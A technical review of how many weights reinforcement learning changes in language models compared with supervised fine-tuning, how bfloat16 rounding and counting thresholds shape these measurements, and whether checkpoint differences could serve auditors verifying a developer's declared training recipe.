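# Sparsity and Rank of Reinforcement-Learning Weight Updates in Language Models, and Their Value as Forensic Evidence

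## Post-training, weight updates and how weights are stored

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts so that the model produces the text its developers want. Developers train in stages, and after each stage they can save a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights. A stage may use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own answers, or supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce answers written in advance. Can an outsider tell which of the two a stage used, given the checkpoints from before and after it?

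Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's stored weights unchanged, and that separate runs from the same starting point change overlapping sets of weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Path Not Taken* that these changes avoid the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly, whereas supervised fine-tuning favours those directions and changes nearly all the weights.

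Such a test would appeal to an auditor checking a developer's declared training recipe, because it would need little more than two files of weights. Other proposals require more from the developer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that an inspector re-run the declared training between randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. This requires the developer's code and data, and the scheme's randomised data order does not work when a model generates its data as it trains. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer write a signed record during the run, which a verifier can use to gain confidence that the model had no undeclared updates. Their method cannot be used on a model whose developer kept no such record. The method in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) is the closest to a test on weights alone.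 It compares a trusted base checkpoint with an unknown later one and scores how closely the difference resembles the effect of training on harmful examples. But it assumes that the later checkpoint came from supervised fine-tuning, which an auditor may doubt.

### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain a model by running it over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusting the weights so that it predicts each next token better. Everything after that is post-training. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, follows the usual order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then two shorter stages on selected and longer documents. The variant that reasons at length before answering then goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with verifiable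 rewards, in that order. The institute released the intermediate checkpoints, so anyone can compare one stage with the next.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with example responses and trains the model to give those responses a higher probability. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer supplies prompts and a program that scores the model's own responses, for example by checking whether a final answer is correct or code passes a unit test. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Preference training instead relies on people's rankings of responses, or on a second model trained to predict those rankings (a reward model). *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes preference training, where a learned model judges the responses, from RLVR, where a program does. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026),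 the developers of the Mellum 2 models used a checking program because every prompt in their collection allowed an unambiguous check and a separate reward model would only have added noise.

Three algorithms come up again and again:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) scores responses sampled from the model, compares each score with the prediction of a second network, the critic, and limits how far one update can shift the model's probabilities.
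- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the critic and compares each response with other responses to the same prompt.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) samples nothing during training; it works through fixed pairs of responses and makes the preferred one likelier relative to the rejected one.

Most RLVR runs use GRPO, which scores each response as (r − mean) / standard deviation, where r is the response's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*). Suppose the model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the correct answers and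 lowers that of the wrong ones. Some developers also add a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the one that training started from. Others, including Miahi and Belilovsky, omit this penalty.

SFT and RLVR are more closely related than their names suggest. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two objectives. SFT lowers the average of −log π(y|x) over a fixed set of examples, while reinforcement learning raises the average reward over responses that the model itself samples. Both move the weights along the gradient of log π(y|x), which reinforcement learning multiplies by the reward. SFT is a special case of reinforcement learning, with an implied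 reward of 1/π(y|x) for the example response and zero for every other response. The implied reward is therefore largest for examples that the model was unlikely to produce. It is 1,000 for an example with a probability of one in a thousand, and 2 for an example with a probability of one half.

Much of the later argument therefore concerns where the training data come from. On-policy data are responses sampled from the current model (in reinforcement learning, the "policy" is the model that acts). Fixed data are examples from people or other models, and they do not change as the model changes. The distinction is slightly less strict in large training systems, where the machines that generate responses often run on weights a few steps old. Miahi and Belilovsky call this off-policy delay. Mukherjee and colleagues use a wider term, in-distribution data, for any text that closely matches what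 the current model would produce. This includes on-policy data and can include fixed data, such as the preference pairs in a DPO run whose starting model has already had SFT on the same material.

Rejection sampling, a common recipe, falls between the two methods. The model generates many answers, and the developer keeps the correct ones and runs SFT on them, so the loss is the SFT loss but the data come from the model itself. Researchers also disagree about what counts as reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues include DPO and several similar preference methods among their seven reinforcement-learning algorithms, while Jiang and colleagues reserve the name for methods that sample from the model during training. An auditor who asks whether a developer "used reinforcement learning" needs to choose a definition first, because flagging a DPO run would be correct under the first definition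 and a false alarm under the second.

### The update, and how far one step moves a weight

For one weight matrix W, the update is the entry-by-entry difference

ΔW = W(after) − W(parent),

where the parent checkpoint is the one from which the stage started. A model has hundreds of such matrices, and an inspector computes a ΔW for each. The choice of parent matters a good deal. If someone subtracts the Olmo 3 base model from the final reasoning model, the result is the sum of an SFT update, a DPO update and an RLVR update, and the largest of them can hide the others. Even the stage before the last may not be what one expects: Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran the official recipe of the older OLMo 2 1B, which has two RLVR stages in a row. The parent of the second one is itself a product of reinforcement learning.

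Training builds up ΔW in many small steps. At each step the trainer runs the model on a batch of responses and computes a gradient for every weight, that is, how strongly and in which direction the objective would change if that weight moved a little. An optimizer turns the gradients into movements. The usual choice is Adam, or its close variant AdamW, which moves each weight by

η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

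Here η is the learning rate, which the developer sets; m̂ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients; v̂ is a running average of their squares; and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient holds steady at 0.001, m̂ and √v̂ are both 0.001, so the weight moves by η. If a second weight's gradient holds steady at a hundredth of that, m̂ and √v̂ are both a hundred times smaller, but their ratio is still one, so this weight also moves by η. Under plain gradient descent, the second weight would move a hundred times less than the first.

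The size of Adam's steps depends on how consistent a weight's gradient is. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the positive and negative values cancel in m̂ but not in v̂, and the weight moves by much less than η. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, calculated that a step can be at most 1.165η under one common setting of the two running averages, and 7.3η under the default in PyTorch, the standard software library. Miahi and Belilovsky use a looser maximum of 10η and treat η as the practical case. Singh, who trained robot-control models, found that most steps were much smaller than η. One learning rate per step is therefore a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for a weight with a steady gradient, but probably too high for a typical weight.

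Reinforcement learning usually uses a far lower learning rate than SFT. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) and *WildTrace* (2026) report typical settings. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' report on OLMo 2, and *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) show how widely settings vary.

| Source | SFT learning rate | Reinforcement-learning rate |
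|---|---|---|
| *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* | 4×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁶ |
| *WildTrace* | 8×10⁻⁵ | 1×10⁻⁶ |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious* | 4×10⁻⁶ (best in a sweep) | 3×10⁻⁷ to 5×10⁻⁷ |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | none | 3×10⁻⁶ |
| *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* | none | 1×10⁻⁵ |

In the first two rows, the SFT learning rate is 40 and 80 times the reinforcement-learning rate. But the ranges overlap, and the GRPO run in the last row used a higher rate than the best SFT run in the OLMo 2 sweep. DPO's learning rate is similar to those used for reinforcement learning, at 1×10⁻⁶ in *WildTrace*. If a property of the update results from small steps, it will depend on the learning rate, and it will distinguish SFT from reinforcement learning only as long as developers keep using the customary rates for each.

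### Sixteen bits per weight

Most developers save checkpoints in bfloat16, which stores each number in 16 bits. One bit holds the sign, eight hold a power of two, and seven hold a fraction that places the number between that power and the next. Seven bits can represent 128 values, so bfloat16 divides the interval between one power of two and the next into 128 equal steps, however wide the interval is.

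A weight of 0.05 lies between 2⁻⁵ (0.03125) and 2⁻⁴ (0.0625). The format divides that interval into 128 equal steps, so adjacent values are 2⁻¹², or about 0.00024, apart. It cannot represent 0.05 exactly, so the computer stores the nearest available value, 0.050049, whose neighbours are 0.049805 and 0.050293. Programmers call this spacing the ULP, for "unit in the last place". It is finer for smaller weights. Near 0.001 it is 2⁻¹⁷, or about 0.0000076, which is 32 times finer than near 0.05. Relative to the weight, the spacing stays between 1/256 and 1/128 of its size.

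The steps of reinforcement learning are tiny compared with these gaps. A step of 10⁻⁶ is about 1/244 of the gap around 0.05, and this mismatch explains much of the reported sparsity.

If a trainer added such steps directly to a 16-bit weight, rounding would erase most of them. Trainers therefore usually add every step to a master copy of the weights kept in 32 bits, where adjacent values near 0.05 are about 0.000000004 apart. They round the master copy to 16 bits for the heavy computation, and again when they save a checkpoint to publish. Zhu and colleagues point out that verl, a widely used framework for reinforcement learning, also keeps its optimizer's running averages in 32 bits. However, Singh examined 12 open codebases for robot-control models and found that nine have a default or documented recipe that stores trainable weights in bfloat16 with no master copy. RLinf, which trains such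 models by reinforcement learning, is among the nine.

Developers rarely release the master copy, so an inspector comparing two published checkpoints can usually compute only the difference between rounded weights. A zero in that difference means that the two values rounded to the same number, though the weight itself may have changed. Rounding can also make a tiny change look large. If a master weight goes from 0.049926 to 0.049928 between two saved checkpoints, it crosses the midpoint between two representable values, and the saved weight jumps from 0.049805 to 0.050049, a change about 120 times larger than the actual one.

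### Singular values, rank and LoRA

So far we have considered each weight separately. The claim about directions concerns whole matrices, and understanding it requires the singular value decomposition, which we can explain with a 2×2 matrix.

A matrix turns one list of numbers into another. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) turns (1, 1) into (4, 4), which has the same direction and four times the length. It turns (1, −1) into (2, −2), which has the same direction and twice the length. These two perpendicular directions are the singular vectors of W, and the stretching factors 4 and 2 are its singular values. (In general the output direction differs from the input direction, so each singular value has a pair of vectors.) The singular value decomposition writes W as a sum with one term for each singular value. Here the first term has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and the second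 has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first term is the best approximation to W that uses a single direction. That direction, which has the largest singular value, is the principal direction. Real weight matrices have thousands of singular values, and researchers treat some number of the largest as principal.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. W has rank 2, the maximum for a matrix of its size. The number of zero entries does not determine a matrix's rank, as three possible updates to W show.

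| Rows of ΔW | Unchanged entries | Singular values | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) and (0, 0) | 3 of 4 | 0.1 and 0 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) | 2 of 4 | 0.1 and 0.1 | 2 |
| (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) | 0 of 4 | 0.2 and 0 | 1 |

The second update leaves half the weights alone and has full rank. The third changes every weight and has rank 1.

The number of non-zero singular values is also sensitive to tiny changes. If the last entry of the third update changes from 0.1 to 0.1001, the singular values become roughly 0.2 and 0.00005. The rank is now 2, though almost all of the update still lies along one direction. Researchers therefore also use measures of effective rank, which give more weight to the large singular values. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), one SFT update looks almost like random noise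 by a simple count but very unlike it by a measure that gives more weight to the top directions.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, forces the update to have low rank. The developer freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update: ΔW = BA. In the small example, B is a column (b₁, b₂) and A is a row (a₁, a₂), so the update has the rows (b₁a₁, b₁a₂) and (b₂a₁, b₂a₂). With suitable values, this can produce the first and third updates in the table. It cannot produce the second, which needs b₁a₂ to be zero, because setting either b₁ or a₂ to zero also makes one of the two diagonal entries zero. LoRA is attractive because it requires training far fewer numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but a rank-8 LoRA update to it needs only 65,536 trainable numbers.

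Developers use LoRA with both SFT and reinforcement learning, so a low-rank update is not by itself a sign of either. Results with LoRA in reinforcement learning vary. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which rank-1 LoRA matched full training. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* reports that GRPO with LoRA was unstable in preliminary experiments and uses full training instead.

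## Counting how many weights changed

The simplest thing to measure about an update is how many of its entries are zero. Update sparsity expresses this as a share of all the weights:

update sparsity = 1 − (number of changed weights) / (total number of weights).

If a model had eight weights and training changed two of them, the update sparsity would be 75%. A high value means that training changed only a small share of the weights. The model itself need not be sparse, as Mukherjee and colleagues point out, because the unchanged weights keep their earlier values. In a model with 8 billion weights, an update sparsity of 76% still means that training changed about 1.9 billion of them.

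The formula does not specify when a weight counts as changed. We call the rule that decides this the probe. Researchers have used several probes, and switching between them can change the result for the same checkpoint by almost 30 percentage points.

### The first measurements

Mukherjee and colleagues took pairs of public checkpoints from Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files. Each pair had one checkpoint from before a stage that the researchers class as reinforcement learning and one from after it.

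| Algorithm | Checkpoint after training | Trained on its own responses | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | no | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | no | 95.2% |
| KTO | Eurus-7b-kto | no | 96.0% |
| KTO | Llama-3-Base-8B-SFT-KTO | no | 81.2% |
| SimPO | Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO | no | 86.5% |
| ORPO | mistral-orpo-beta | no | 76.9% |
| GRPO | deepseek-math-7b-rl | yes | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | yes | 86.0% |
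| PPO | math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | yes | 80.8% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | yes | 77.0% |

KTO, SimPO and ORPO are preference methods that, like DPO, learn from fixed data. PRIME trains on the model's own responses and rewards intermediate steps as well as results. The ten values range from 68.5% to 96.0%, so between 4.0% and 31.5% of the weights changed. The paper's abstract gives this as a "subnetwork" of 5% to 30% of the weights. If reinforcement learning includes only methods that sample from the model, just four of these checkpoints count, and their values range from 68.5% to 86.0%.

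For supervised fine-tuning, the same researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B and 70B with the Tülu 3 models that the Allen Institute made from them by SFT, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with Eurus-2-7B-SFT. Only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged. Each of these SFT checkpoints is also the parent of a model in the table, so the comparisons cover both training stages for three models. In Tülu 3 8B, for example, SFT changed at least 85% of the weights and DPO then changed less than a fifth.

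These comparisons were uncontrolled. Each model's developers chose the data, learning rate and number of steps, and did not always publish them. The SFT and reinforcement-learning stages of a single model also start from different parent checkpoints. The results therefore describe the two kinds of training as developers practised them, but cannot show which factor causes the difference. Auditors also work with checkpoints whose training they did not control, so for them the small sample is a bigger problem than the lack of control.

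The paper's appendix lists another ORPO model, mistral-orpo-alpha, at 53.2%, well below the stated minimum of the range. It also lists Llama-3-Instruct-8B-SimPO at 76.4% and gives the 86.5% figure for a different SimPO checkpoint, so one of the two tables probably has a wrong label.

### The fixed tolerance

Mukherjee and colleagues count two bfloat16 values as equal if they differ by no more than 10⁻⁵. They cite the limits of numerical precision and note that PyTorch uses the same tolerance by default when it checks gradients. A tolerance makes sense for comparing the results of calculations, because rounding errors can make equal quantities come out slightly different. Stored weights can be compared exactly, because any two that differ are at least one full bfloat16 step apart. Applying the tolerance to them only leaves real changes of 10⁻⁵ or less out of the count.

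Which changes are those? Between one power of two, 2ᵉ, and the next, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 2ᵉ⁻⁷ apart. A change of one step therefore escapes the count when

2ᵉ⁻⁷ ≤ 10⁻⁵.

Since 2⁻¹⁷ is about 0.0000076 and 2⁻¹⁶ is about 0.000015, the largest e that satisfies this is −10. That interval ends at 2⁻⁹, or 0.00195, so the probe misses a one-step change in any weight smaller than about 0.002. It also misses two-step changes in weights below half that size, and the number of steps it can miss keeps growing as the weights shrink. Zhu and colleagues give the extreme case of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, which counts as unchanged even though it has moved by 128 bfloat16 steps.

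Only a minority of weights are smaller than 0.002 in magnitude. Miahi and Belilovsky measured weight magnitudes in five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and found medians between 0.010 and 0.018. The 5th percentile ranged from 0.0008 to 0.0016 across the models. If weights are spread roughly evenly near zero, about 6% to 12% of them would be below 0.002.

But small weights are also the most likely to change in storage, because their steps are smaller. Suppose training moves two weights by 0.000005 each, one near 0.001 and the other near 0.05. The smaller weight has a step of 0.0000076, so its stored value has about a two in three chance of changing. The larger has a step of 0.00024, so its chance is about 2%. If both stored values change, the fixed tolerance discards the change in the smaller weight and counts the change in the larger one.

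The effect is visible in the first paper's appendix, which repeats the count with smaller tolerances. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the count misses a one-step change only in weights smaller than about 0.000002 in magnitude, so it is close to an exact comparison.

| Checkpoint | Unchanged at 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged at 10⁻⁶ | Unchanged at 10⁻⁸ | Difference between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-SimPO | 89.1% | 60.3% | 59.4% | 29.7 points |
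| math-shepherd-mistral-7b-rl | 80.8% | 53.2% | 52.5% | 28.3 points |
| Eurus-7b-kto | 96.0% | 73.1% | 71.8% | 24.2 points |
| Tülu 3 70B DPO | 95.2% | 87.8% | 87.6% | 7.7 points |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.4% | 76.1% | 76.0% | 5.3 points |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 77.0% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 1.8 points |
| deepseek-math-7b-rl | 68.5% | 68.1% | 68.1% | 0.4 points |

Nearly all of the difference arises between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, as expected from the derivation, because at 10⁻⁶ the count misses one-step changes only in weights below 0.00024.

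The correction varies so much between models that it changes their ranking by sparsity. Math-shepherd looks considerably sparser than deepseek-math at 10⁻⁵ but considerably denser at 10⁻⁸. Eurus-7b-kto's share of changed weights rises from 4% to 28%, so it is no longer the sparsest checkpoint.

Part of the variation probably comes from the parent models. In Eurus-7b-kto, at least 24% of the weights must be smaller than 0.002, because the tolerance can hide changes only in weights that small. Three models with Mistral in their names are among those with the largest drops in the full appendix table, which suggests that Mistral's weights are unusually small, though Miahi and Belilovsky did not measure a Mistral model. The drop also depends on how far training moved the weights, because a small weight that moves by more than 10⁻⁵ counts as changed under either tolerance. This may be why mistral-orpo-beta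 drops by only 3.8 points.

### The relative test

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the weight. In their test, a weight w with the later value ŵ is unchanged if

|ŵ − w| ≤ η · max(|w|, |ŵ|), with η = 10⁻³.

For bfloat16 values, this test is the same as checking whether all 16 bits are identical. Two different stored values are at least one step apart, and a step is never less than 1/256 of the larger value, or about 0.39%. The test allows a difference of only 0.1%, so only identical values pass. The values 0.049805 and 0.050049 from the earlier example are neighbours in bfloat16. They differ by 0.00024, while the test would allow a difference of only 0.00005.

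An inspector could compare the bits directly, without any arithmetic. Miahi and Belilovsky do this for consecutive optimizer steps, a much finer comparison, and find that about 99% of the weights stay the same.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a fixed tolerance can also count weights as changed when their bfloat16 values are identical. For example, 1024.001 and 1024.002 differ by more than 10⁻⁵, but both round to 1024 in bfloat16. This can happen only if the weights are compared before rounding, because two bfloat16 files would both store 1024. All the models in the first study were in bfloat16, so its tolerance can only have made updates look sparser than they were. Its percentages are therefore upper limits on the share of stored weights that training left identical.

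Zhu and colleagues used the relative test to examine twelve checkpoints trained by RLVR and three trained by SFT. They trained one of the fifteen themselves, and the rest were public.

| Parent | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RLVR, five checkpoints | 36.3% to 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLVR | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RLVR | 68.3% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | RLVR | 69.5% |
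| Qwen3-4B | RLVR | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR, two checkpoints | 79.7% and 79.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RLVR | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |

RLVR thus left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT 0.6% to 18.8%. RLVR still changed fewer weights than SFT when measured with the better probe, but the gap between the least sparse RLVR checkpoint and the sparsest SFT checkpoint was about 17 points, compared with more than 50 between the headline ranges of the first study. The gap is narrower partly because of the choice of models. Every RLVR value below 60% comes from a checkpoint trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, and the two lowest come from ProRL, a project that trained one of its models for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles.

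The two rows for Qwen3-14B-Base are the most informative, because the SFT and RLVR checkpoints come from the same project, share a parent model, and were both trained on mathematical data. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while RLVR left 68.3% unchanged. This pair still does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the learning rate and the length of training may have differed.

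### The same checkpoints under both probes

*Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study of why models trained by reinforcement learning are hard to merge, returned to the fixed tolerance and counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 10⁻⁵. It includes two models from the previous study, DeepScaleR and DeepCoder. Both descend from the 1.5-billion-weight parent and were trained with GRPO, DeepScaleR on mathematics and DeepCoder on code. The share of unchanged weights in DeepScaleR is 53.8% under the relative test and 77.4% under the fixed tolerance. In DeepCoder, the shares are 45.5% and 70.3%.

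Both studies report the same 2.8% for the SFT stage that produced the parent. This is what one would expect if SFT had moved most weights by far more than 10⁻⁵, in which case the tolerance would have almost nothing to hide. A fixed tolerance therefore does more than shift all the numbers upwards. It inflates the sparsity of gentle training and leaves that of heavy training alone, and so exaggerates the contrast that an auditor would want to use. In this example the gap between DeepScaleR and its parent's SFT stage grows from 51 points to about 75. (Even so, one SFT checkpoint in the table by Wu and colleagues reaches 60%.)

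However, the tolerance may not explain the whole discrepancy. It could produce a 24-point gap only if at least 24% of the parent's weights were smaller than 0.002. Miahi and Belilovsky found that only 5% of the weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a related model of the same size, were below 0.0016. Unless the parent's weights are much smaller than those of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two groups must also have differed in something else, perhaps the files they downloaded or the number format they converted them to.

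A third set of counts supports the exact comparison. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, counted bit-identical weights in released checkpoints and found 76% for the DPO stage of Tülu 3 8B. This matches the first paper's figure at 10⁻⁸, so two separate groups agree when they count in equivalent ways. The count is also highly repeatable for a fixed parent and recipe. Shiromani re-ran the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B twice from its released parent, following the published recipe but shuffling the data differently each time. After rounding to bfloat16, the re-runs left 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights identical, compared with 47.9% in the released model.

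Shiromani found that the reinforcement-learning and DPO stages of the Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and Zephyr models, all with 7 or 8 billion weights, left between 26% and 79% of the weights unchanged. The 26% figure is well below the headline range of either 2025 paper and only about 7 percentage points above the highest share for any SFT checkpoint in the second paper.

### Number formats and larger thresholds

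Even an exact comparison depends on the format in which the weights are stored. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared two copies of a 30-billion-weight model's weights before and after each optimizer step of a GRPO run. Only 0.54% of the weights stayed the same in the 32-bit master copy, but 99.4% did after rounding to bfloat16. The optimizer changed almost every weight, but nearly all of the changes were too small to alter the rounded value.

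At the other extreme, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of its tensor (the block of weights it belongs to). Verma applied this threshold to two reinforcement-learning runs, a full fine-tune of a 14-billion-weight model after 200 steps and a LoRA run on a 32-billion-weight model after 100 steps. In both, the share of changed weights was 0.00%.

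The next table gives the smallest change each probe would detect in a tensor with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is typical of the models that Miahi and Belilovsky measured.

| Probe | Weight near 0.05 | Weight near 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the 32-bit copy | 0.000000004 | 0.0000000001 |
| Relative test or bit comparison in bfloat16 | 0.00024 | 0.0000076 |
| Fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ in bfloat16 | 0.00024 | 0.000015 |
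| 1% of the standard deviation in bfloat16 | 0.00024 | 0.00021 |

The relative test uses a cut-off proportional to each weight's size. The fixed tolerance does the same for larger weights but applies an absolute cut-off to small ones. The last probe uses nearly the same absolute cut-off for every weight in the tensor, and a weight needs many steps to reach it. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, covering 0.0002 would take 200 full-sized steps, all in one direction, so a count of zero after 200 steps is almost guaranteed.

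From this result Verma concludes that the 5%-to-30% subnetwork is a "folk claim" and that the update consists of tiny shifts spread across the weights. The 32-bit measurement above fits the claim about tiny shifts. But the zero count does not contradict the counts by Mukherjee, Zhu and their colleagues, because a weight's stored value can change when the weight moves by much less than 1% of a standard deviation. The zero count is also unexpected if Verma compared bfloat16 weights. In that format, a single step between adjacent stored values exceeds the 1% threshold for any weight more than about 2.6 standard deviations from zero, and among billions of weights some of these should have changed. Either the comparison used 32-bit copies, or the training kept no such copy, in which case rounding would have frozen the large weights.

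Verma also reports how far each model moved overall, measured as the norm of the update divided by the norm of the weights. The table gives 0.00101% for the full fine-tune, but the percent sign is almost certainly a mistake, because the same table gives changes of about 0.0011, without a percent sign, for the two groups that hold most of the weights. The intended figure is probably 0.00101, or about 0.1%, which would agree with the movements of 0.06% to 0.15% that Shiromani found in Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

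The two SFT stages of Olmo 3 moved the weights by 15% to 16% on the same measure, at least a hundred times as far. Verma's threshold would probably count most of their weights as changed, since a typical weight moved much more than 1% of a standard deviation. For these models, at least, a threshold tied to the size of the weights would distinguish the two kinds of training more clearly than a count of identical bits.

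## How rounding, step size and training length produce sparsity

In the GRPO run that *SparseRL-Sync* examined, each optimizer step changed more than 99% of the weights in the 32-bit master copy, but more than 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same because the changes were too small to alter their rounded values.

### One weight, one step at a time

For example, a weight might be stored as 0.050049 in a run with a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁶, the rate that Miahi and Belilovsky used. Each optimizer step has four stages.

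1. The trainer computes the weight's gradient, which is almost never zero. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of gradients were non-zero throughout training, whichever model or learning rate they used.
2. Adam turns the gradient into a movement. If the gradient is steady, the movement is about one learning rate, or 0.000003.
3. The trainer adds this movement to the 32-bit master copy, which is fine enough to record it almost exactly.
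4. The trainer rounds the master copy to bfloat16 for the next round of computation. The next stored value up is 0.050293, and the master weight has to pass the midpoint, 0.050171, before it rounds to that value.

| Steps taken | Master weight | Stored weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500488 | 0.050049 |
| 1 | 0.0500518 | 0.050049 |
| 40 | 0.0501688 | 0.050049 |
| 41 | 0.0501718 | 0.050293 |

The stored weight stays the same for 40 steps, then changes by one full bfloat16 spacing. At a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, which is plausible for supervised fine-tuning, the same change takes about 6 steps.

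When training begins from a 16-bit checkpoint, each master weight starts exactly on a stored value. Later, it can lie anywhere between two midpoints. If all positions are equally likely, the chance that one step crosses a midpoint is the step divided by the spacing, which is 0.000003 / 0.000244, or about 1.2%. Zhu and colleagues give a simpler rule, that a stored weight changes when the step is at least about half a spacing. This rule is right for the first step of a run but too strict afterwards, because a much smaller step can change the stored weight if the master weight is already close to a midpoint.

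For simplicity, this example assumes that every step equals the full learning rate, that all the steps go in the same direction, and that the learning rate stays constant. It also leaves out weight decay, a small pull towards zero that some trainers add. The assumption about direction matters most.

### About 99% of stored weights survive each step

Miahi and Belilovsky measured the effect in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights: three sizes of Qwen2.5, a Llama 3.2 and a Gemma 3. They trained each model with GRPO on mathematics problems for 400 steps, with four random seeds, and compared the bfloat16 weights bit by bit after every step. On average, 98.9% to 99.4% of the weights did not change in a step, depending on the model. More than 98% were unchanged at every step.

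The paper leaves some doubt about how these runs stored their weights. Its main text describes a 32-bit master copy, but the appendix calls the main results "pure BF16" and presents a run with a master copy as a separate check. That run, on the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, stayed above 99.4%, so the per-step figure does not depend on the answer. (Figures for longer intervals might.)

Rounding alone would not produce sparsity this high if every weight moved by a full learning rate. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and each master weight moves by 3×10⁻⁶ from a random position between midpoints. About 10% of the stored weights would then change at each step. The measured share is about 1% or less, so typical steps must be well under a tenth of the learning rate. Singh also found, in robot-control models, that most of Adam's steps are much smaller than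 the learning rate.

In the same calculation, weights smaller than 0.004, which have finer spacing, make up about 15% of all weights but account for almost two-thirds of the changes.

The age of the responses used for training made little difference to sparsity. In one experiment, Miahi and Belilovsky had the model generate new responses only every 32 steps, so most of the training used responses from an out-of-date copy of the model, but per-step sparsity stayed above 98.5%.

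### Training software that sends only the changes

Large reinforcement-learning systems use separate machines to generate responses and to train the model, so the generating machines frequently need updated weights. Sending a full copy of a 7-billion-weight model in bfloat16 means transferring 14 GB. If 99% of the weights haven't changed since the last transfer, most of that data is redundant.

PULSESync, which Miahi and Belilovsky released in 2026, transmits only the weights that changed. After a step, the trainer compares the new bfloat16 weights with the previous ones and sends a compressed list of the changed positions and their new values. The receiving machine overwrites those positions. Because the list holds values rather than differences, no rounding error builds up over many updates, and the receiver can use a checksum to confirm that its copy matches the trainer's bit for bit.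 In six runs over the public internet, the average transfer was 108 MB, about 130 times smaller than the full model.

A companion method, PULSELoCo, covers communication between several trainers that each take four or eight steps independently before combining their results. Each trainer sends only the changes large enough to alter a bfloat16 weight and keeps the rest in a 32-bit buffer until they add up to that size. Across four models, trainers sent 3.6% to 5.2% of the entries per round, and final accuracy matched that of trainers that sent everything.

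### From 99% per step to 36% per run

In the RLVR checkpoints that Zhu and colleagues examined, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged at the end of training. If each step had changed a random 1% of the weights, 37% would have been unchanged after 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰) and less than 2% after 400.

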